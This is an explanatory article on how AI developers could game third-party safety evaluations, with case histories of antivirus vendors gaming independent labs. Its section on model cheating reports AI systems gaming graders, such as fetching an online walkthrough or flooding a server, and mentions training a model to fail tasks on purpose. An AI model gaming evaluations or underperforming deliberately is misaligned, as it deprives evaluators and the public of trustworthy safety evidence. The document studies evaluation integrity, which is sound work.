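# How developers can game third-party AI safety evaluations, and which test designs resist it

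## What is a third-party safety evaluation, and what counts as gaming one?

An AI safety evaluation is a test or review of how much harm an AI system could do and how well its developer has guarded against that harm. Developers run many of these evaluations themselves and publish the results in a system card, a document that describes a model and its safety tests at release. Outside organisations run others.

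People who write product standards sort tests by who carries them out. In first-party testing the maker tests its own product. In second-party testing the buyer or user does. In third-party testing it is someone with no stake in the sale. The strict definition, which Electropedia's *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013) takes from an international standard, requires independence from the supplier and also from the interests of users. AI usage is looser: a third-party evaluation is any test or review by an organisation that is neither the developer nor under its control. So a bank that tries three chatbots before licensing one is a second party, while a government institute that tests the same chatbots counts as a third party. (On the strict definition you could quibble, since governments use chatbots too.)

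### Benchmarks, red teams and audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so that different systems get comparable scores. AILuminate, from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, is a typical safety benchmark. It covers twelve hazard categories with over 24,000 prompts per language. MLCommons publishes about half of them for practice and keeps the other 12,000 private for the official test. AI models tuned for the job then check whether each response violates the standard.

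Most of the grades compare a system with a reference system. A system is graded "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many violating responses as the reference, "Fair" if it gives more than one and a half times as many, and "Very Good" if it gives less than half as many. "Good" covers the range from half to one and a half times as many, so it means roughly as safe as the reference. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold, which is fewer than 0.1% violating responses.

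In a red-team exercise, people try to make a system misbehave or to find out what it can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) recruits experts in the relevant field for this. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes two approaches. In scenario-based probing, the tester works through set steps, such as those of a particular crime. In goal-based probing, the tester starts from a broad aim, such as making a lot of money, and sees how far the model gets. Red teaming goes deeper than a benchmark but takes far more labour. Testers usually try each scenario only once, so the results depend heavily on who the testers were.

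An audit examines the company as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. The auditor may take measurements, but also verifies specific statements, which requires non-public information. For example, after a benchmark has measured how often a model gave harmful answers, an auditor with access to the company's records can check whether customers actually get that model.

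Five evaluators matter most for what follows:

- AISI, a research body inside the UK government, tests the most capable ("frontier") models for cyber, chemical and biological misuse, for autonomy and for weak safeguards, often before release.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at the federal standards agency NIST, evaluates models and develops better measurement practice.
- METR, a nonprofit, studies what AI agents can do on their own, assesses developers' risks and monitoring systems, and investigates incidents.
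- Apollo Research tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend.
- MLCommons runs AILuminate and other shared benchmarks.

### Why a low score can be the good one

A safeguard test measures whether a system refuses or blocks harmful use, and a high score favours the developer. A dangerous-capability test measures whether a system can do something hazardous, such as break into a network, and a low score favours the developer.

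Developers' own safety rules give them a reason to want low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes a two-stage process. The developer first assesses whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. If it does, the developer must apply mitigations, evaluate whether they work, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the model stays under the threshold, the developer avoids most of that work and delay.

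A careless or half-hearted test therefore makes the developer look better, by raising the score on a test of safeguards or lowering it on a test of abilities. Safeguards look strong if nobody tries hard to break them, and a model looks weak if nobody tries hard to bring out its abilities. Evaluators call the work of bringing out abilities elicitation, and it includes better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts and extra training.

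A model that refuses every question about viruses will do well on a safeguard test and poorly on a capability test, even if it could answer many of the questions correctly. Brundage and colleagues therefore want evaluators to have versions with minimal safety mitigations when they measure capability.

(The incentive to look weak isn't universal, either. A developer that sells security tools may be glad to advertise a high score on a hacking test.)

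### Why a test result is worth money

A buyer can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot writes decent emails, but testing whether it would help a stranger make a nerve agent takes rare expertise, many attempts and knowledge of how the developer built the safeguards. Much of that knowledge is confidential, some of it for good reason, since a detailed description of a safeguard can help people get around it. Developers also use some systems only internally, so outsiders cannot test them.

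Even when an outside assessment is published, readers may have to take much of it on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but readers cannot retrace the reasoning.

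Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, said in insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) that companies were building AI into their products with "no standardized way of evaluating product safety". Economists would expect this to cause adverse selection, in which worse products drive out better ones because buyers can't tell them apart. A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one without paying for as much safety work. Brundage and colleagues argue that rigorous audits would fix this by making quality visible, and that developers who pass would gain an edge in procurement and perhaps useful evidence in court. Insurers could also price the risk. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out assessments, so they have an interest in demand for them, though this doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

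It also has an awkward corollary. Until somebody finds out, an undeserved pass sells as well as a deserved one.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents outside tests as a way for developers to be accountable without publishing everything, with outsiders seeing the sensitive material and reporting evidence and conclusions. Anthropic also said there that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, which is known as embedded evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an outside opinion on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

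The Frontier Model Forum's more detailed account lists three jobs for a third party. The first is confirmation, in which the assessor checks the developer's own work, for example by rerunning a test in which a model fell narrowly below a danger threshold. The second is robustness, in which the assessor uses different methods to see whether the safety conclusion still holds. The third is supplementation, in which the assessor provides expertise the developer lacks, such as biosecurity knowledge, and designs tests for the developer's internal use.

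Supplementation is closer to consultancy than to an outside check. It may well make a model safer, but the public has little reason to treat it as an independent verdict. The Forum also says that developers engage the assessors, at the times and depths the developers think most informative. A developer can sincerely want all the benefits on the Forum's list and still strongly prefer one result over another.

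### Four routes to a better result

Gaming an evaluation means making its reported result more favourable without a matching improvement in the property the test should measure. On a dangerous-capability test, a more favourable result is a lower score.

Take an invented developer, Larkspur, with an invented chatbot called Finch. Larkspur has four routes open to it.

1. It can submit a different system. Larkspur sends the evaluator a Finch with an extra filter that blocks doubtful requests, then sells Finch without the filter because customers find it annoying. (Qihoo 360, a Chinese antivirus vendor, got into trouble with product testers over a real case of this kind.)
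2. It can tune to the test. Larkspur trains Finch on a benchmark's practice prompts, plus thousands of rewordings, until Finch refuses them all. The same harmful request in an unfamiliar form still gets an answer.
3. It can choose what to report. Larkspur commissions four red-team exercises, two of which go badly, and the system card describes the other two.
4. It can influence the evaluator. Larkspur lets the evaluator know that next year's contract will go to a "constructive partner", and the evaluator's draft loses its harshest paragraph.

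All four routes also work on dangerous-capability tests. Larkspur could submit a weaker checkpoint (a version of the model saved earlier in its development) or train Finch to fail a particular kind of task.

Only the route through the evaluator depends on a weakness in the evaluator. A careful evaluator can still run a flawless test on the wrong system, or write an honest report that Larkspur never publishes. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. This influence gives developers an opportunity to game evaluations, but doesn't by itself show that any have done so.

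The general principle is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when people with a stake in a measure act to raise it, its earlier correlation with the property it stood for stops being a reliable guide to that property. A little notation shows why. Write a system's score as

$$s = q + t$$

where *q* is the safety that the test should measure and *t* is whatever belongs to this particular test, such as its phrasing, its grader or the version of the system that went in. While nobody works on *t*, it behaves like noise, and systems with a higher *s* will mostly have a higher *q*. Once developers can work on *t*, and find it cheaper to raise than *q*, a high score may be mostly *t*.

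### Honest mistakes, and models that cheat

A large *t* does not prove bad faith. A system can overfit, meaning it fits the particular test better than the general problem, without anyone intending it. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, which can include test questions that somebody has posted. This is called contamination, and the developer may not know about it.

Ordinary model selection has a similar effect. Suppose Larkspur has ten checkpoints, each of which truly gives a violating answer to 5% of harmful prompts. It runs each on a separate random sample of 400 prompts and keeps the one with the fewest violations. By luck alone, the winner will show a rate of about 3.4% on average. Publishing that figure would overstate Finch's safety, even if Larkspur reports it truthfully. With 12,000 prompts per sample, the same procedure would lower the winner's rate by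 only about 0.3 percentage points. Running the winner once more on fresh prompts would remove the bias. AISI takes a related precaution by keeping its elicitation tasks separate from its final test tasks, because reusing them can make a model look more capable than it is.

Gaming differs from innocent overfitting in what the developer knew and intended, which can't be determined from the score alone. Both are equally misleading to a customer who relies on the score, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding on a penalty. Innocent overfitting can also become gaming. Once Larkspur's engineers learn that the test questions were in the training data, they are knowingly misleading customers if they publish the score without a warning.

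Cheating by the model is a separate category, in which the model takes a forbidden or unintended shortcut during the test. The developer need not have done anything to the test or its results. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, define this cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented the task. They divide it into two types. In "solution contamination", the model finds the answer during the test, which CAISI distinguishes from contamination of the training data. In "grader gaming", the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task.

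CAISI's logs contain examples of both. In a hacking exercise where the goal was to find a secret string, OpenAI's GPT-5 fetched an online walkthrough and submitted the string it found there. In another test, GPT-4o had to make a server hang by exploiting a specific vulnerability. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the scorer accepted the result.

CAISI found that cheating produced a successful solution in 0.3% of logs on the exercise with secret strings and 4.8% on its internal version of the vulnerability test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports higher rates from the UK's AISI, ranging from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, over 475 runs per model. But AISI counted attempts while CAISI counted successes, and they used different tasks and mostly different models, so the gap is weak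 evidence of a trend. Both institutes treat their figures as lower bounds.

Cheating of this kind often works against the developer, because it makes a model look more capable than it is and so, on a dangerous-capability test, more dangerous. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes manually reviewing transcripts to keep successes achieved by cheating out of its published capability results. Evaluators working to a release date may not have time for this review, and cheating can still badly damage a result, as AISI says it did in METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

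## How did security vendors game independent product tests?

Antivirus buyers, like buyers of AI systems, can't easily check safety themselves, so they rely on independent labs that test how well products stop malicious software (malware). Some vendors have got good results from these labs without improving their products.

### What an antivirus test measures

In the simplest kind of test, a lab exposes the product to a set of malicious files and a set of harmless ones, then counts its mistakes. Virus Bulletin, a British testing body, runs a well-known test of this kind called VB100. Version 1.4 of the *VB100 Methodology* calls for 1,000 to 2,000 malicious Windows programs recently seen in circulation and 100,000 legitimate files. A product fails if it stops fewer than 75% of the malicious files or raises false alarms on more than 0.05% of the legitimate ones (50 files). Without the limit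 on false alarms, a product that blocked every file would get a perfect score.

Virus Bulletin then sends the vendor a list of the product's mistakes and allows at least a week to dispute them. A vendor might show, for instance, that a sample was corrupted and couldn't have harmed anybody.

AV-TEST in Germany and AV-Comparatives in Austria run a wider range of tests, including speed tests. One example, AV-Comparatives' *Impact of Security Software on System Performance* (2015), mainly concerns the component that checks files as the computer uses them. Checking takes time, so a vendor can make its product faster by checking less.

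Vendors use good test results in their advertising. AV-TEST supplies them with certificates and logos for this purpose, and Trend Micro (2015) promoted its 100% score in a test by AV-Comparatives. According to Abrams (2007), who worked for the vendor Eset, the antivirus researcher Andrew Lee said at a 2007 workshop for testers and vendors in Reykjavik that antivirus testing exists mainly for marketing.

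### Qihoo 360 and the borrowed engine

Qihoo 360, a Beijing company with revenue of about $1.4 billion in 2014, gave away its antivirus software. The software had four detection engines, which determine whether a file is malicious. Qihoo had developed one, QVM, and licensed another from the Romanian vendor Bitdefender. Users could switch engines on and off, but most people never change such settings, so the defaults largely determine how much protection they get.

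By early 2015, Qihoo had risen from the middle ranks to tie for first with Bitdefender and Kaspersky in AV-TEST's latest Windows 8.1 test, according to Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences*.

The labs had outside help in discovering the problem. *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He, 2015) reports that on 20 April 2015 an anonymous Chinese writer published an article asking how AV-Comparatives could tolerate Qihoo's cheating. The anonymous article appeared on a platform owned by Baidu, which had a competing antivirus product. AV-Comparatives investigated, and the other two labs joined in. Qihoo responded by accusing Baidu and another Chinese rival, Tencent, of also submitting special versions for testing.

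On 30 April the labs published a joint statement, *AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior*. They said that every product Qihoo had submitted had the Bitdefender engine on and QVM off. As far as they could determine, every version generally available in Qihoo's main markets had Bitdefender off and QVM on. According to the labs' test data, the settings in the public versions would give users considerably less protection and more false alarms.

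Qihoo admitted that it had also turned on detection of cracked software and the key generators used to unlock it for the tests, and had directed the product's online lookups to servers nearer the labs. It confirmed the difference in engines only after several requests. The labs revoked all the certifications and rankings they had given Qihoo's products that year.

According to Computerworld, the labs received Qihoo's software from the company because it was hard to get outside China. Downloading it themselves would not have guaranteed that they tested the version customers used, because some copies with the test configuration were on what the labs called "ostensibly public sections" of Qihoo's websites.

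Qihoo 360 replied that it had declared the configuration when it submitted the product, and that the labs had confirmed it. It kept the outside engine off for the public because most of its users had weak computers, a constraint it thought didn't apply in a lab.

The first part of this has some merit. AV-Comparatives' report on its March test noted that Qihoo's entry used the Bitdefender engine and not QVM, according to a passage quoted in a forum thread by FleischmannTV (2015), *Testing bodies AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate*. So at least one lab knew which engine it was testing. But it could know that without knowing that most customers ran a different engine, and the labs were complaining about that difference.

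Qihoo also argued on Facebook that all Chinese vendors modify their domestic products for foreign tests because Western labs count as malware some add-ons that Chinese users want. That might justify changing which programs the product flags, but it is a poor explanation for replacing the detection engine.

According to He, Qihoo called AV-Comparatives' standards out of date at a briefing in China on 4 May and said it would quit that lab's tests. South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute* reported that it was leaving all three labs. The break with AV-TEST was short, if it happened at all. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360 Total Security (Default Engine)* lists a certified Qihoo product in August 2015, with both engines named in its title. In June 2016, 360 Security (2016), Qihoo's mobile app, was advertising a perfect AV-TEST score.

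How much Qihoo gained from the swap is less clear than the labs' statement suggests. In December 2014, AV-TEST gave 5.5 out of 6 for protection to a version labelled as QVM, the same score as Qihoo's global product, which used Bitdefender's engine. That entry is also hard to reconcile with the labs' finding that Qihoo never submitted a product with QVM on. In October 2017, AV-TEST tested a later product in two configurations. The default engine scored 1 out of 6, and the version with engines from Bitdefender and another vendor, Avira, scored 4. That gap is large, but it comes from different software tested more than two years after the scandal.

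### Tencent and the list of file names

While the labs were dealing with Qihoo, AV-TEST noticed that Tencent's product had become much faster from one month to the next. Andreas Marx of AV-TEST told iTnews what happened next (*Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests*).

AV-TEST measured speed by running a set of ordinary programs with the antivirus switched on. Tencent's scanner skipped exactly those programs, which it identified by file name alone. Its list included AcroRd32.exe, Adobe's PDF reader, but other programs on it were much less common. When AV-TEST chose new programs for the next month's test, Tencent added their names. The lab then renamed the programs, and the product slowed significantly.

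Renaming is a good check because it shouldn't affect a scanner that isn't rigged for the test. If the speed had come from better engineering, the scanner would have stayed fast after the renaming.

Tencent's list of exempt names was in all its recent public versions, according to a Virus Bulletin statement reproduced in Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*, so customers got the same program as the lab. The list gave normal users minimal benefit and put them at risk, because a criminal who knew about it could get malware past the scanner by giving it an exempt name. Tencent still scored 99.6% in a real-world protection test that March, Softpedia reported. A detection test reveals this kind of weakness only if some of its malware happens to have an exempt name.

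Labs also had difficulty hiding their choice of programs. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin told The Register (*Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests*, 2015) that Tencent's software had many feedback systems, which sent data from every user back to the company. A lab's computers would send this data too, which could reveal the programs the lab had chosen.

The three labs revoked the affected awards from 2015. They had earlier found their own names in the code of products from Baidu, Tencent and Qihoo, which implied that the software behaved differently depending on where it ran. They accepted Baidu's and Tencent's explanations after finding that this code gave no significant advantage and in some cases seemed to be a disadvantage. Code that can recognise a lab is therefore grounds for suspicion, but the labs penalised Tencent because of the change in speed.

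In the comments under Cluley's article, a former antivirus developer writing as "drsolly" blamed the testers. He argued that anyone testing security products should expect deviousness, and that randomising the file names would have taken a few minutes of programming. Another commenter replied that Tencent had agreed to the rules and then tried to cheat. Drsolly was surely right that randomising the names was easy, as AV-TEST's own renaming showed, but that doesn't excuse a vendor that made its customers less safe to get a better speed score.

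### The WildList, a test with the questions announced

Tencent had to work out what AV-TEST would use, but for years Virus Bulletin told vendors which malware would be in its VB100 test. Under the older rules in Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures*, a product had to detect everything on a shared list of malware, the WildList, and raise no false alarms on a set of clean files. Virus Bulletin announced in advance which edition of the list it would use and when submissions were due.

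Joe Wells, an antivirus researcher, started the WildList in the early 1990s to identify which viruses were infecting real computers ("in the wild"). Researchers knew of thousands of viruses, but only a small percentage seemed to be spreading this way. Testers had good reasons to adopt the list. It directed vendors' attention to viruses that were doing damage, gave every product the same target, and came with checked samples, whereas some testers' collections were full of junk. Harley (2010) still saw value in the sample checking after most of his colleagues had lost faith in the list.

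But vendors can easily cover a short public list. Bontchev's 1999 conference paper *The WildList—Still Useful?* put the list at two to three hundred viruses, out of more than 43,000 known. One major vendor had said publicly that it would concentrate on the listed viruses and treat the rest as secondary. Vendors printed the resulting test awards on their boxes.

Vendors also had plenty of time to prepare. Marx and Dessmann (2007), in *The WildList is dead, long live the WildList!*, found that each monthly edition usually came out about 40 days or more after the month it covered. Some testers used an edition that was already three months old, to give vendors time to finish adding the samples. A virus could be five months old before a product faced it in a test. Harley and Lee noted in *Call of the WildList* that WildList participants could also get the underlying test samples. A vendor with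 the samples could write a detection rule for each one and be sure of a full score.

Vendors even had some influence over the questions. Most of the people who reported viruses to the list worked for antivirus companies, and a company has little reason to report a virus that its own product misses. Marx and Dessmann called this possibility speculation, but Bontchev had a suggestive case. By December 1998 a virus called ColdApe had infected hundreds of sites that the editor of Virus Bulletin knew of, because it sent him a taunting email each time it spread. Many of the victims were customers of Network Associates or Symantec. Neither vendor had reported it to the WildList. (Bontchev worked for a competitor.)

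At the Reykjavik workshop, Myles Jordan of Microsoft said that the industry clung to the WildList because tests based on it were easy to pass. Hawes asked why, in that case, some products failed every time. AV-Comparatives' *The “undead” WildList* gave several reasons: VB100 also failed products for false alarms, the list included some very old viruses, and not every vendor received the sample collection. eWeek's *The Anti-Malware Certification Problem* complained that an excellent product could lose its award, and perhaps some contracts, by missing one obsolete Windows 95 virus.

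According to Abrams, the workshop agreed almost unanimously that the WildList no longer measured how well a product protects its users. The list covered only malware that copies itself, and criminals had largely moved on to trojans, which don't. Marx and Dessmann cited one vendor's count that trojans made up 83% of new malware in the first half of 2007. AV-TEST was receiving about 225,000 new malicious files a month, while the WildList added about 20 entries. Many of those files were minor variants of one another, so the real gap was smaller but still very large.

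Suppose a product detects every listed virus and 70% of all other malware, and that listed viruses account for a tenth of the attacks its users face. It scores 100% on the test and stops 73% of the attacks:

$$0.1 \times 100\% + 0.9 \times 70\% = 73\%$$

Virus Bulletin's *The wild WildList* (2007), a comment piece, still defended the list, crediting its fixed standard with improving detection across the industry. This is plausible, since a vendor that adds detection for every listed virus does protect people against those viruses. Bontchev had advised that failing on a few hundred well-known viruses shows a product is bad, but passing shows only that it is worth considering.

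### From a shared list to fresh threats

Testers changed both the samples and how they exposed products to them. According to Cyren, the WildList Organization began to list malware that doesn't copy itself when it released an extended list in August 2011. By then, most of the main testers had added or switched to what they called dynamic testing, according to Harley and Lee.

WildList tests were usually static, meaning the product scanned files that never ran. AV-Comparatives' Real-World Protection Test instead takes its threats from sources that are infecting people at the time, mostly on the web. The product gets credit for blocking the website, recognising the downloaded file or stopping the program once it starts behaving suspiciously, so the test rewards defences that a scan of stored files wouldn't test. A vendor also can't prepare for a particular web page that the lab hasn't found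 yet.

VB100 changed more slowly. Version 1.2 of Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Methodology* still based certification on the whole WildList, though it allowed a product to miss 0.5% of the samples. By version 1.4, Virus Bulletin had replaced the list with freshly acquired malware. VB100 remains a static test in the plan for 2026 (Virus Bulletin, 2025), and Virus Bulletin has warned that static tests cannot show the full protection a product gives in real use.

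A lab that uses fresh samples has less time to check them before the test. Virus Bulletin now does some of the checking afterward and throws out unsuitable samples. Vendors have a reason to dispute only the samples they got wrong, so Virus Bulletin makes the final decision on which to exclude.

None of this would have stopped Qihoo. An engine that is better than the one customers get will also do better on fresh malware.

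### Which of these acts broke a rule?

Qihoo's was the clearest breach, though the rule about settings had a loophole. The VB100 procedures required the tester to use a product's default settings, so that the result would apply to ordinary users. Qihoo supplied copies whose defaults differed from those in the version ordinary users had, so a tester could follow the rule and still get a result that didn't apply to them. AV-Comparatives treated this as a breach of contract. Its first notice, which Enju (2015, *AV-Comparatives*) copied to a forum, referred to "an infringement of the testing agreement".

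The labs described what Tencent had done as gaming and said they expected vendors to behave in an "open and ethical manner", but they didn't cite a particular clause. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization, an industry body, was harsher, saying vendors had bypassed the "rules of engagement". Still, Tencent submitted its real product. It exploited the test's recognisable file names, and the labs punished it for the purpose of the list.

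Vendors that covered the WildList broke no rule, because passing required full coverage. If a vendor claimed only that its product detected the listed viruses, the claim was true and the improvement was real. "100% detection" became misleading when a box or website presented it as a measure of general protection.

Virus Bulletin's later rules address several of these problems. It publishes a result whether or not the vendor likes it, and it may postpone a test if the vendor has seen the samples while fixing a technical fault. It can still accept a specially configured product, but its report must disclose any change that could affect the result, such as an unusual engine configuration. Under that rule, Qihoo could have asked for a test with Bitdefender's engine on, and readers would have known that the score was for a version most users didn't have.

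## What happened when vendors and testers fought over access and scoring?

NSS Labs, a testing company in Austin, Texas, went further than Virus Bulletin and tested products even when their vendors had refused to take part. According to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Vs NSS Labs, Round 2*, NSS held that any product good enough to sell should be open to testing, and that it would buy a copy if it had to.

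### CrowdStrike's attempt to stop a bad review

CrowdStrike's Falcon protects companies' computers and depends on a live connection to CrowdStrike's servers. In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS to test Falcon privately, but was unhappy with the work, partly because the tests had treated legitimate programs such as Skype as malicious, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019). NSS did more testing, but this didn't resolve the dispute with CrowdStrike. While they were discussing a third round, NSS announced that it would also include Falcon in a public comparison of rival products.

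CrowdStrike declined to take part and blocked NSS from buying Falcon. NSS got a copy anyway through Constellation, a company that had a licence for it.

On 10 February 2017, CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs, seeking an emergency order to stop it from publishing anything about Falcon. NSS was about to present its results at the RSA Conference, a large security trade event that started four days later. The US District Court for the District of Delaware denied the request in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.*

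CrowdStrike mainly argued that the contract for the private test ruled out a public one. The court read the contract more narrowly, as barring NSS from using confidential information from the private test in a public test, and wasn't convinced that NSS had done so. CrowdStrike also said that NSS had taken its trade secrets. The judge read the unpublished report and found none, since NSS had only measured how Falcon responded to attacks and had not described how it worked.

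The court then compared the harm on each side. If the report was wrong, CrowdStrike could rebut it in public, and the exchange would help buyers decide how far to trust NSS. But if vendors could block a report whenever they questioned the tester's methods, NSS's business would be at risk. Even a delay would hurt NSS, because the software changes so fast that nobody wants last year's results.

The judge was a bit optimistic about the public exchange. NSS's chief executive, Vikram Phatak, told CyberScoop that the ongoing lawsuit limited what NSS could say, though NSS did publish a detailed reply in March.

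### The score, and the retraction

NSS gave Falcon a score of 74.17%, while three other products of the same newer type, from Cylance, SentinelOne and Invincea, scored above 99%. Falcon ranked 12th of 13 products and got a "caution", the lowest of NSS's three ratings, according to Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike’s Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*, which put the price of the NSS report at $2,500.

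CrowdStrike disconnected Falcon from its servers partway through the test, then called the test incomplete. NSS replied that it had not given Falcon a zero for the unfinished parts, and that Falcon had missed several attacks before the disconnection.

On this point NSS had the better of the argument. Suppose Falcon faced only half the test, and would have stopped every attack in the other half. On a simple average its score would have been about 87%, still far behind the other three. And if a vendor can cut off its product in the middle of a test, it can make any test incomplete and then complain about it. (A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers has the same switch.)

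In May 2019 the companies reached a confidential settlement, and NSS retracted the result and apologised. It said that its testing was incomplete and that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled", meaning that the part of the product that blocks attacks was not properly turned on. This is roughly the reverse of the Qihoo 360 case, in which the lab's copy had stronger settings than the customers' copies.

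NSS's admission is weaker evidence because it was part of a deal whose terms are secret, and NSS had reasons to want the litigation over. Still, NSS named a specific fault that was embarrassing for a testing company, so the configuration probably was wrong.

Nobody knows what Falcon would have scored with the right settings, and buyers had been reading the bad score for more than two years. When the court let NSS publish the results, it had described them as "likely true and legitimately obtained".

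### Licences that forbid testing

CrowdStrike's standard terms barred third parties from using its Falcon software and prohibited "any competitive analysis on the Products". Clauses like these let a vendor veto tests, because a testing lab must either keep the vendor happy to get permission or test without it and risk a lawsuit.

NSS argued that it had never had to click through the terms, so it couldn't have known what Constellation had agreed to. The court accepted this on the evidence so far. It added that if anybody had broken the contract, it was Constellation, and that any breach was in the past, so there was nothing left to forbid.

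This was a thin victory for testers. A customer who lends a lab a copy could still face a claim, and NSS could hardly plead ignorance of CrowdStrike's terms a second time. The court did cite the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, a US law that voids terms in form contracts that stop a party from assessing a product's performance. But it cited the law to show that the public has an interest in such assessments, and didn't rule that CrowdStrike's clause was void. (Proposals for legal protection for AI testers respond to much the same problem.)

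### AMTSO's protocol

In September 2018 NSS filed its own lawsuit against CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), the industry body that had criticised Tencent. AMTSO had more than fifty members, including NSS. According to the National Law Review, it had about three vendors for every tester, a ratio AMTSO said reflected the market.

The suit was about a testing protocol that AMTSO's members had adopted that May. To comply, a lab writes a test plan with its methods and schedule. Before the test starts, it formally notifies the vendors and publishes the plan so they can point out problems with the design. AMTSO's *Standards Commentary Phase 2 (non-members)* describes another round of comments after the vendors have finished any disputes over the results. AMTSO must publish comments from vendors that chose to be "Participants" in the test. The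 protocol doesn't specify which tests labs should run.

AMTSO defended this by arguing that testers make mistakes, and that vendors waste money and engineers' time on opaque or unfair tests. Its president, Dennis Batchelder, also said that the standard ruled out undisclosed advantages for vendors who pay more, according to SecurityWeek's *Testing Firm NSS Labs Declares War on Antivirus Industry*. ESET had complained that NSS agreed to correct the errors in its 2017 results but did not correct all of them. The Falcon test is also a decent argument for AMTSO's side, because CrowdStrike would surely have noticed that prevention was not properly enabled if it had reviewed the setup in advance.

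NSS objected that a vendor with the test plan could tailor its product to the test. SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs drops antitrust suit against AMTSO, Symantec and ESET* summarises the complaint as giving vendors the answers before the exam. The WildList and Tencent's list of file names had already made this concern credible.

Who is right depends a lot on what the plan contains. A lab that collects its malware during the test can publish its whole method without naming any samples, because it doesn't have them yet. But if the plan names the samples, or the programs the lab will use to measure speed, vendors know what they will be tested on. Even a bare schedule helps a vendor somewhat, because the vendor could put extra analysts on duty that week. So notice of the method does help vendors, but less than NSS suggested.

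NSS also alleged a boycott. According to its complaint, a Symantec employee emailed AMTSO's members in May 2018 to say that Symantec would not deal with a testing company that didn't follow the standard, and other vendors announced the same policy two days later. Labs such as NSS earned part of their income from private tests for vendors, so a boycott would put financial pressure on them to follow a standard that was supposed to be voluntary.

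AMTSO denied all the allegations and pointed out that an NSS employee had served on the group that wrote the standard. NSS replied that the vendors could easily outvote the testers and had done so.

### The Justice Department and the dismissal

In April 2019, MLex's *Cybersecurity testing standards under antitrust scrutiny at Justice Department* reported that the department had opened a civil investigation into whether the vendors were shutting out testers. In June, the department intervened in the lawsuit on a narrow point.

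US courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", without looking at their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", by examining whether the agreement harmed competition. A 2004 law exempts standards organisations from the per se rule if their procedures meet certain conditions, including a "balance of interests" so that no single group dominates.

AMTSO said that it qualified for the exemption. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the US Department of Justice urged the court to require evidence before granting it, since AMTSO had admitted that vendors outnumbered testers. The department noted that even a rule requiring 70% of votes doesn't produce real consensus if one group has most of the votes. It didn't say that NSS's allegations were true.

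In August 2019, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the suit, *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation*, without needing to decide whether the exemption applied. NSS had not alleged facts suggesting that AMTSO or ESET had joined a conspiracy, and ESET had voted against the standard, which NSS's lawyer said was because it wanted a more restrictive one. NSS also hadn't properly defined the market or shown that the vendors had power in it. The standard, including its provision for advance notice, was voluntary, and NSS was still testing without it.

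The judge gave NSS a month to file a better complaint, without deciding whether advance notice makes tests easier to game. NSS dropped the case in December instead, and NSS Labs (2019) said AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced in its structure". An AMTSO board member called the suit "disruptive, expensive, and without merit".

Testing labs still use the protocol. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test methodology* (2026) is a test plan that follows AMTSO's template, and AMTSO's *SE Labs Q1 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026) lists a test that covered CrowdStrike, ESET, Microsoft and Symantec, among others.

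### What became of NSS Labs

NSS had already softened its approach in its 2019 comparison by removing the names of vendors with low scores. Its new chief executive, Jason Brvenik, called this policy "promote, not demote". Buyers could no longer use the report to find out which products to avoid, which would have been the most useful thing about the Falcon result if the result had been right.

A private equity firm quietly bought NSS in October 2019, and NSS closed a year later, blaming the pandemic. Former employees told SearchSecurity (*NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil*, 2020) that the company had been running out of cash well before the pandemic. Some thought the antitrust suit had been unwinnable and expensive, though they didn't know what the lawsuits had cost. NSS had filed one of the two lawsuits itself, and its most famous test result was wrong, so the evidence doesn't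 support the claim that vendors sued an honest tester out of existence.

### MITRE's test without a ranking

MITRE, an American nonprofit, took a more cooperative approach. It maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques that hackers use, and began running ATT&CK Evaluations in 2019. MITRE's staff pick real hacking groups, imitate their attacks step by step on a test network, and record what each security product detects. The best-known series, Enterprise, runs every year.

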